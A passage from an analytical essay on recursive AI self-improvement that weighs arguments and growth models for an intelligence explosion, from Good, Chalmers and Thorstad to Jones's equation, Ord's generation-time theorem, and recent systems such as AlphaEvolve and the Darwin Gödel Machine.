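Hall adds a logical point that weakens Good's inference. If people can build an AI exactly as intelligent as they are, it could presumably build another like itself, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI could build anything better. Running the AI faster doesn't guarantee that it could. Hall calculates that ten years of progress in hardware would let the same AI do a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but if there is a limit to what the AI can do, it would only reach that limit sooner.

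Hall answers the sceptics with two examples of processes that have kept improving. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, and by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the other example, the scientific community, more convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get stuck in their assumptions, but the community keeps learning because others try different assumptions, some of which fit the world. That also answers the argument from bias, since a community can search among biases. Hall concludes that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a community of scientists.

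This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement must always stall, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion. As science has improved its methods over the centuries, the number of scientists has also grown enormously, and so have their budgets and instruments. We therefore can't tell from the history of science how long a fixed group of researchers, or a fixed stock of computers running artificial researchers, could keep up the pace.

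Hall expected a slower takeoff than Vinge feared. He thought human-level AI would first have to reach the standard of research scientists, and that takeoff would require a whole community of such systems. He also predicted that the early ones would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. That prediction now looks wrong, since programming is one of the first parts of AI research that AI has taken on at scale.

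His account also bears on premise 4, about human understanding. If people can keep learning without limit, then with enough time they can understand anything a machine can discover. Hall found this heartening. But closing the gap in understanding would still take time, and people don't have enough of it in the tenth iteration argument.

### From one program to a whole laboratory

As recently as 2015, Yampolskiy described recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no known working software. He meant a program that several times replaces its own code with something better.

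In the 2020s the main subject became what Ord called "indirect" improvement, in which scientists use ever better software to develop AI. His examples include finding better methods for training neural networks, designing a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments on them. AI laboratories do all of this work, and none of it requires a program to edit itself. Ord notes that leading companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor.

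The way people build AI helps explain the shift. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, so nobody can improve it much just by tidying its source code. Better models come from better data, training methods, experiments and chips, all of which are part of a laboratory's research process.

Researchers still build self-editing systems, and many still stop improving after a while. Zhang and colleagues review programs that revise their own answers, instructions, memory, weights or surrounding code. One method, Self-Refine, has a language model criticise and rewrite its own output, and the gains level off after a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, depends on outside tests and on standards that people designed.

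Zhang and colleagues suspect that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's. They propose that a system can keep improving itself only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings, and they think current models can't. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no scale for measuring the threshold. Some of the evidence they cite also suggests a simpler explanation, that a model correcting itself without outside feedback can't reliably tell which changes are improvements. A laboratory gets that feedback from experiments and from many people with different ideas, so it has the main advantages Hall saw in the scientific community.

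When the loop is defined this broadly, the argument can start with a tool that does part of the work, as in Asimov's story. It no longer needs to start with Good's ultraintelligent machine, or even a self-sufficient seed. But the broader definition also makes the machine's contribution harder to measure. A laboratory that hires more researchers and buys more chips will probably produce better models even if AI does none of the research. Yampolskiy excludes such gains from recursive self-improvement. By his rule, a system does not become better at improving itself by buying more memory, though it may by inventing a faster kind.

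## Does each improvement make the next one harder to find?

In most fields of research, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, because people make the easy discoveries first. But in recursive self-improvement, each better machine can also do more research than the one before it. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of the next improvement or the amount of research available to find it.

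### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers describes three stages leading to superintelligence. People first build human-level AI. They then extend the method they used to produce AI+, his term for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He thinks people could extend programming, machine learning or artificial evolution in this way, but not brain emulation on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. In the last stage, AI+ builds better AI, and the process repeats until it produces AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

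The last stage depends on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligence. Suppose people score 100 on some measure and the best machine they can build scores 110. Under the thesis, a designer 10% better than people can build a machine at least 10% better than people's best, so the first machine can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133. The measure could be another ability, such as programming, as long as better programmers can create systems that are better programmers by at least the same proportion.

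Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, whose design ability he takes to be only a little above the average person's. Turing designed a computer, and the average person would have designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so the example can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid that problem by talking only about design ability, but then it is unclear why Turing's advantage should count as small, or whether his machines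 could design anything. Thorstad is right about the example, and without it the thesis has almost no support, though nothing here shows that the thesis is false.

The thesis also doesn't specify how much effort each improvement takes. A machine that scores 110 might take a week or a thousand years to build its successor, and either would satisfy the thesis.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

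Thorstad also argues against an intelligence explosion, by which he means accelerating growth that lasts until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He starts with the burden of proof. Such growth would be extraordinary, so he wants strong evidence for it, and a period of rapid growth isn't enough. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model, it became infinite by 2026. But he cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

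His main empirical objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the deep and wary ones. In the 1950s the US drug regulator approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

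The best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. According to Thorstad's account of their work, research productivity fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and chipmakers kept the law going by using far more labour and money.

Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of the work and can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. He adds that physics limits how much further chips can improve, since transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, he argues that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million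 times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Physical limits are a weak objection to a series of only ten steps, because they show that growth must stop somewhere but not that it will stop soon. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit. Ord similarly argues that accelerating growth could be a good description over many orders of magnitude, even if a ceiling eventually ends it.

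The objection about computing power is stronger, but it depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. However, chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about a hundred.

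Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI gave the best reply to Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find, in the discussion of an online digest of the paper, *Summary* (Harris, 2024). He pointed out that standard models of economic growth assume strong diminishing returns to innovation and still predict hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity by a finite date, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. He relied on a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which puts the odds of AI causing explosive economic growth this century at only about even.

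Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for demanding a strong argument, and he thought nobody had supplied one. He also said that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy. This is a fair defence of the paper, but in making it he concedes that evidence of ideas getting harder to find can't by itself show that the loop will slow down.

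Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than the tenth iteration argument needs, since ten steps can add up to a large change without any acceleration. He allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar middle position after weighing the philosophers' criticism. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

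### Effort and resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) accounts for the effort improvements take by treating self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses cognitive work to improve its own thinking, which lets it do more cognitive work. Yudkowsky asked how large the return on this reinvestment would be and whether it would shrink. He looked for evidence in human evolution, where continued selection for better brains did not seem to bring sharply smaller gains in ability. But that evidence only covers intelligence up to the human level, where Good's explosion begins.

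The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Thorstad explains the terms. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If an AI does its own design work, Bostrom supposes that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Three cases then follow:

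- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and intelligence heads for infinity by a fixed date. In Bostrom's example it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Bostrom supports the last case with Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, as Bloom and colleagues found, and concludes that hardware recalcitrance was rising.

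That conclusion doesn't follow if progress is measured in transistors added. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grows by a factor of about 3 million from 1971 to 2014. A doubling at the end of that period took eighteen times as much research as one at the start, but it added about 3 million times as many transistors. The research needed per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. By Bostrom's definition, the recalcitrance of hardware fell steeply, though not quite as fast as he assumed.

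Thorstad's conclusion can still be right about intelligence. If every doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, then each addition came to require eighteen times as much research effort. He and Bostrom can draw opposite conclusions from the same chip data because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

### Jones's equation

Economists mostly avoid this problem by modelling algorithmic efficiency (how little computation an AI needs to reach a given level of performance), which is easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. This means efficiency doubled about nine and a half times in seven years.

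Their usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency.
- **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is rising.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
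- **λ** (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is above zero if they do.

The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

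If β = 1 and the team stays the same size, each doubling of A halves its growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so the first ten doublings take 1,023 years in total. According to Jones, technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the number of people grew exponentially too.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord explains the substitution that modellers make. The amount of AI labour is the available compute, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, so L = C × A. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

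Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes:

Ȧ/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. When they are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as λ is greater than β.

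Bostrom's cases fit the same equation if λ is 1 and A stands for intelligence. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, and recalcitrance that falls as 1/I corresponds to β = 0. When β = 0, proportional gains never get harder, which is a much stronger assumption than an explosion requires.

Papers use the letter r for two quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) follows Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in using it for a ratio, which is λ/β in this simple model. The ratio measures the returns to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both quantities exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can be far apart. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 3.5 and the exponent is 1.5.

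### Ten doublings

The same equation shows how long ten doublings of efficiency would take. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. In the table, AI does all the research with fixed compute, and the first doubling takes one year.

| λ | β | Ratio λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
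| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 years | 6.5 years | about 30 years |
| equal to β | equal to λ | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.3 | 5 months | 8 weeks | about 4.7 years |

In the top row each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and in the bottom row each takes 19% less time. If doublings kept shortening at that rate, infinitely many would fit into about 5.3 years. Real development would depart from the equation before then, partly because each iteration needs some minimum time.

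All three rows end with AI 1,024 times as efficient as at the start. Even the slow one takes only 30 years, compared with 1,023 years for the fixed-size team with the same β. In this model, diminishing returns make each doubling take longer but never end the series. Chalmers's shrinking gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% are a more severe kind of diminishing return, because their total levels off.

Premise 3, that people or machines can repeat the step many times, therefore doesn't require λ to exceed β. The comparison matters more for premise 4, because people have a much better chance of understanding ten doublings spread over 30 years than ten in under five years, the last of which takes two months.

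### What the estimates show

Bloom's result for chips, an eighteen-fold fall in productivity over about 21 doublings, is a fall of about 13% per doubling. In Jones's equation, that makes β roughly 0.2 if λ is 1. If λ is lower, β is lower in the same proportion, because duplicated work then accounts for part of the fall. The returns to research, λ/β, are therefore about 5 either way. That is far above the threshold of one, so chips would easily pass the test for acceleration even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

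Chips weren't doing the research, so improving them didn't set off an explosion. Doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. The example shows only that a large fall in research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration. We can infer little from it about software, where β may be quite different.

For software, researchers can use growth rates to estimate the returns. When research inputs and efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ/β in Jones's equation equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. If inputs grow by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, the returns (λ/β) are about 1.5.

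Two studies apply this sort of reasoning to the history of software and AI algorithms, one by Ege Erdil and others in 2024 and one by Eth and Davidson in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that both find progress would not accelerate without further feedback loops, such as AI contributing labour to the research. In other words, ideas get harder to find in software too. Eth and Davidson then ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research, in which case whether progress accelerates depends on how λ compares with β.

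The answer is uncertain. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls the picture mixed but says returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Using Eth and Davidson's approach, Tadepalli calculated returns for efficiency of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

In the simple model above, that interval allows almost any outcome. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about three years with returns of 2.52 and more than 3,000 years with returns of 0.45.

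### Why human research may be a poor guide

These estimates come from periods when people did the research, and AI systems doing research could differ in ways that change both λ and β. People have to spend years learning what is already known before they can add to it, and they need longer as knowledge accumulates. Thorstad accepts that this is one cause of falling productivity and that it would affect AI less. But he thinks the main cause is that any sensible researcher, human or artificial, finds the easy answers first, so the remaining problems are harder. If he is right, AI would lower β without bringing it to zero.

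Copies of an AI could share their results immediately and avoid duplicating one another's work, which would raise λ. But they might also all have the same ideas, which would lower it. Hall credited the success of science to people trying different assumptions, and a thousand copies of one model may offer less variety than a thousand scientists.

The quality of researchers could also change. Chip designers in 2014 faced harder problems than their predecessors in 1971 with much the same brains, whereas later AI systems could be more intelligent as well as more numerous. Jones's equation with C × A leaves out this possible increase in intelligence. Ord says it models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and is therefore something of a lower bound on what might happen.

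Tadepalli sees a problem in the opposite direction. If L is just a quantity of labour, then enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, and some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and we all act on the same view when we choose whom to hire. If many copies of a mediocre AI can't do the work of a better one, doubling efficiency adds less useful research than the equation implies.

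Human history is the longest record of a feedback loop like this one. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Growth accelerated for a very long time, even if ideas were getting harder to find, and the loop broke in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children.

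The failed forecast of an infinite population supports Thorstad's point that an accelerating trend can end abruptly. But that trend ended because better technology stopped leading to more people, whereas in AI research, better software would once again supply more labour directly.

Past returns may also be higher than future ones, because AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements and can't make them again. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

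## How long does one iteration take?

The equations for research returns treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement sped up research as soon as someone found it. In practice, a laboratory first has to build, test and start using the improvement. Calculating the speed of the loop therefore requires knowing how long each iteration takes as well as how many there are. Asimov's dates leave about sixty years for the ten steps behind the Machines, whereas ten generations of his Universal AC would take at least ten million years.

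### Solomonoff and Moravec

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modelled a loop whose steps get shorter. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would allow more artificial scientists, who would shorten the halving time again.

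In his equations, the number of scientists becomes infinite at a date he called the "infinity point", which depends on spending. If one year's budget could initially buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the infinity point comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it comes after 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

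Solomonoff thought infinities like this one usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, so he didn't expect anything to become infinite. In the eleven-year case, he thought the computer science community would grow at least a hundredfold.

Ord gives a simpler version of the model. If AI does all the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed makes the artificial researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The model leaves out the growing effort each doubling has required and the time needed to manufacture a new generation of chips.

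In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumptions that would still lead to infinite knowledge. He supposed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each rise with knowledge, then knowledge becomes infinite by a fixed date, although Moravec had expected growth to stay tame in that case.

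*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) uses an equation in which ability grows at a rate equal to ability raised to some power. With any power above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time, but this takes longer the closer the power is to 1. If ability starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it reaches infinity in one year with a power of 2, ten years with a power of 1.1, and a hundred years with a power of 1.01.

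Moravec also found growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of ability, ability follows a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date, so double-exponential growth is super-exponential but not singular.

In the power-law models that economists use, all super-exponential growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Other continuous equations allow a narrow range of growth that is super-exponential but not singular. Ord argues that this range becomes very wide once a model includes the time each step takes.

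### Continuous and stepwise growth

Ord compares the self-improvement loop to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If they were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. We can treat steps that short as a smooth rise, but an iteration of AI research may take months or years.

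The choice between a continuous and a stepwise model can determine whether ability becomes infinite. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. In a continuous model, it becomes infinite after one year. In a stepwise model, where the machine adds the square of its ability once a year, it is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. After ten years it is a number with 209 digits, which is still finite.

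The continuous model reaches infinity because improvements compound infinitely many times within the year, while in the stepwise model they compound once. A finite number of steps that each add a finite amount always gives a finite total, however fast the amounts grow.

Ord calls the time one iteration takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each iteration improves ability. A loop that doubles ability every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time, but the quadrupling loop has twice the generation time. Even with a fixed generation time, the doubling time can shrink towards zero if each iteration multiplies ability by more than the one before.

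Generation time also differs from the interval between product releases. A company with several overlapping projects could release a model every two months even if each took a year to develop, and an improvement in one model might not contribute to another until the first model's year of development was over.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem covers loops whose steps can vary in both length and size. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth iteration and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to ability. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

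- The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

The proof is short. If the durations don't have a finite total, only finitely many iterations can happen before any given date, and their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, ability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many iterations. If the durations have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many iterations finish by a fixed date, and ability passes every finite level before that date.

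For improvement to become unlimited in a finite time, the iteration times must add up to a finite total. This happens if each iteration takes half as long as the one before, but not if the nth iteration takes 1/n years. In that case the total (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) grows slowly but without limit, even though each iteration is shorter than the last. The gains must add up to an unlimited total, but they don't have to grow from one iteration to the next. Each iteration can add the same amount, or the gains can shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

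Ord illustrates the theorem with two examples. In the first, the nth iteration takes time 1/n and multiplies ability A by 2^A, but growth is not singular because the durations have no finite total. In the second, the nth iteration takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and growth is singular even though the iteration adds only 1/n to ability.

This distinction may matter little to the people living through either example. If durations are measured in years in both examples and ability starts at 1 in the first, then ability in the first example is a number with 620 digits after four iterations, or 25 months. In the singular example, ability rises by 10 in about the first ten years and by 100 in about 64 years, before reaching infinity after about 101 years. For most of a century, the singular loop would look like slow, steady progress. The theorem classifies growth by what happens after infinitely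 many iterations, so we can't use it to judge how alarming the first ten would be.

### Ten iterations on a calendar

The total time for ten iterations depends on how much shorter each iteration is than the last and whether there is a minimum length. In each row of the table, the first iteration takes two years.

| Duration of each iteration | Tenth iteration | First 10 | First 20 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
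| Always two years | 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 200 years |
| Two years divided by the iteration's number | 2.4 months | 5.9 years | 7.2 years | 10.4 years |
| Half the previous one | 1.4 days | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| Half the previous one, but at least a month | 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 11.8 years |

Only the third row allows singular growth. A minimum of one month per iteration rules out such growth but adds less than four months to the first ten iterations. Like other physical limits, this minimum is a weak objection to ten fast iterations.

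Once iterations reach their minimum duration, the pattern of growth depends on the gain from each one. If every iteration adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If every iteration multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, which may still be very fast, since doubling once a month multiplies ability by 4,096 in a year. If the factor keeps rising, growth remains faster than exponential, but ability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

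*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on Ord's discussion of generation time and reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It starts from a standard equation for AI-driven research and adds a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it for more research. Any delay prevents ability from becoming infinite. If the returns to research are above one, growth is double-exponential instead. With the paper's illustrative returns of about 1.39, the total number of doublings eventually grows by about 39% with each delay period.

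Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a laboratory can't get around the delay just by doing more research at once. Suppose a small extra gain in research capability leads to another twice as large one development cycle later, even after allowing for harder problems. More compute and researchers can make the gain grow faster, but it will at most double each cycle. To exceed that limit, the laboratory has to shorten the cycle or get more out of each one.

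### Which loops can AI shorten?

AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) in seconds. Better methods of pretraining, the main stage of training, take months to develop and use. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

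The scaffold loop is the easiest to speed up, because it consists mostly of writing and testing code. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects that if the underlying model stays the same, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will quickly run out of improvements. A loop that takes a few seconds could therefore complete ten iterations in a minute but improve the system very little.

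AI can shorten the work before and after a training run, such as writing code, planning experiments and analysing results. It can also shorten the run itself if it finds a more efficient method, but a laboratory may prefer to use that gain to train a more capable model in the same time. Suppose an iteration takes nine months of research and three months of training. Infinitely fast researchers would cut it from twelve months to three, and any further reduction would have to come from the training.

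Ord discusses a proposal by Eth and Davidson in which each AI system makes training the next one slightly faster. If this speedup could continue forever, the generation time might shrink fast enough for singular growth. Eth and Davidson don't claim that it could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a limit.

AI has the least control over how long it takes to make chips. It can help design a chip for an existing factory much faster, but somebody still has to manufacture and test it. A new manufacturing process also needs new machines and often new factories. AI could shorten some of this work by controlling robots or predicting which experiments will fail, but faster thinking doesn't remove the limits set by materials and equipment.

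These differences help explain why Ord is more cautious than his equations alone might suggest. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he says that a common forecasting mistake is to believe AI research is just programming. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### Four phases

If an explosion did happen, Ord thinks it might go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

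- In phase 0, people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
- In phase 2, research is fully automated and the generation time is close to its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

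The sequence depends on his assumption that each iteration multiplies ability by a roughly constant factor. It would change if the gains shrank early, or if ability reached its ceiling before generation time reached its minimum.

The ceiling could be well below the physical limit on intelligence. Even the best neural network might fall far short of another kind of system running on the same hardware, and the available training data might lack what a machine needs to learn certain skills. Ord adds that limitations in the first AI could stop the process even earlier. Two intelligence explosions that started from different systems might therefore end at different levels.

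Phase 1 matters most for the tenth iteration argument because that is when people have less and less time to study each machine before the next one arrives. This phase could end before the tenth machine.

### Can anyone tell that an explosion has begun?

Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless we already know which equation the growth follows. Both conditions in his theorem are about an infinite series, so growth that looks explosive now could slow down later, and slow growth could still become singular.

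Rising growth rates aren't enough either. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. After a year of this pattern, its ability will be about 310 times the starting level, but it will never become infinite, however long the pattern continues. Ord still counts returns above one as some evidence for an explosion and returns below one as some evidence against. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

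His warning matters less for ten iterations than for infinitely many. A company that knew how long its last three iterations took, and how much each one added, could make a reasonable guess about the fourth without knowing whether growth was singular. Its guess about the tenth would be much less reliable.

Even simple acceleration can be hard to spot in time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell whether they were accelerating or arriving at a steady rate. The observer knows exactly when each one arrived and what each pattern would look like. If each improvement raises ability by 10%, their formula gives about 29 improvements at a 5% error rate and with the paper's illustrative returns, by which point ability has risen about sixteenfold.

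If each improvement doubles ability, the formula gives about eight doublings before an observer would recognise the acceleration, though it is only approximate for steps that large. An observer counting to ten would then have two left. In the version of Li and colleagues' model with no delay and a current doubling time of about 4.5 months, the first eight doublings take about 17 months in total on average, and ability becomes infinite after about 19. Li and colleagues don't offer these figures as forecasts, and real observers would know less than the ideal one, because they see product releases and incomplete records rather than every improvement.

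Extra people and compute can also speed up progress independently of the loop. In Burtsev's model, a loop that has begun to amplify its own gains may at first look like this ordinary progress. To tell the two apart, he wants estimates of how much each improvement contributes to the next development cycle.

Researchers need to settle on a measure before calling growth super-exponential, because the logarithm of the same measure may be growing more slowly than an exponential. Ord shows that this choice doesn't affect whether growth is singular, since growth that is singular on one scale is also singular on the logarithm of that scale.

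Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes one mistake in every hundred on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one in every thousand. At 100%, the average time between mistakes is infinite, although the system has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable. Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might be far more capable.

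### A plain tenfold speed-up

Progress could become dangerously fast even if it never accelerated again after one jump. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and that progress otherwise follows the same curve. People would then face a decade's worth of progress every year. Ten iterations that would each have taken two years would take two years in total, with a new machine about every ten weeks.

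Ord gives one reason why speed is dangerous in itself. If each new model is a much larger jump in ability, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate power. Solomonoff had a similar worry about a scientific community a hundred times its present size. He listed the major inventions and discoveries of the previous century, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He hoped intelligent machines could explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use any that the machines couldn't explain.

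## How much of AI research does AI do now?

By the second half of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and running many of its experiments, while people still chose most of the research questions. This establishes premise 1, that people can build a machine that does useful design work on machines of its own kind. We know much less about how much faster AI improves as a result, because most published figures measure how much work AI does rather than what that work achieves.

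### Systems that improve parts of AI

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to recursive self-improvement was a better way to split up a matrix multiplication that Gemini's training depends on. The multiplication ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improving circuits in production chips.

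Gemini models had therefore sped up the training of Gemini models, but only slightly. Ten successive 1% savings would shorten training by less than 10%. The models and the search procedure stayed the same, so extra rounds did not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. This source of gains must also run out, because no program can multiply matrices faster than the chip allows.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the software around its language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code and tests the new version on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. The language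 model never changed, so the whole gain came from the scaffold.

Each of those 80 rounds could start from any agent in the archive, so the best agent was the product of fewer than 80 successive changes. Those changes still count as iterations, because an agent that is better at coding should also be better at rewriting its own code. The researchers checked this by having the original agent make all the changes, and the gains were smaller. That is some small-scale evidence for premise 2.

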